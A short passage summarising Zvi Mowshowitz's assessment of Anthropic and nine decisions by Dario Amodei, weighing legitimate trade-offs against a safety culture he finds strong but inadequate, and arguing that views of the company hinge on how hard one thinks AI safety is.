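Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot through Amodei's nine decisions and doesn't consider any of them a "nefarious scheme". He thinks other legitimate considerations forced the decision in several cases, sometimes in ways the public could not see. He praises Amodei for answering a critic at length. But he often finds Anthropic deeply disappointing, and thinks its safety culture is relatively strong but still inadequate.

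He says people's view of the company depends on how hard they think AI safety is. If the problems are serious but careful engineering by people who care can solve them, Anthropic is doing well but needs to fix some sloppy operations. If the problems are much harder than that, the outlook is grim whichever lab is ahead. Two people could therefore agree on all 18 items and still judge Anthropic differently because they disagree about how hard the problems are.
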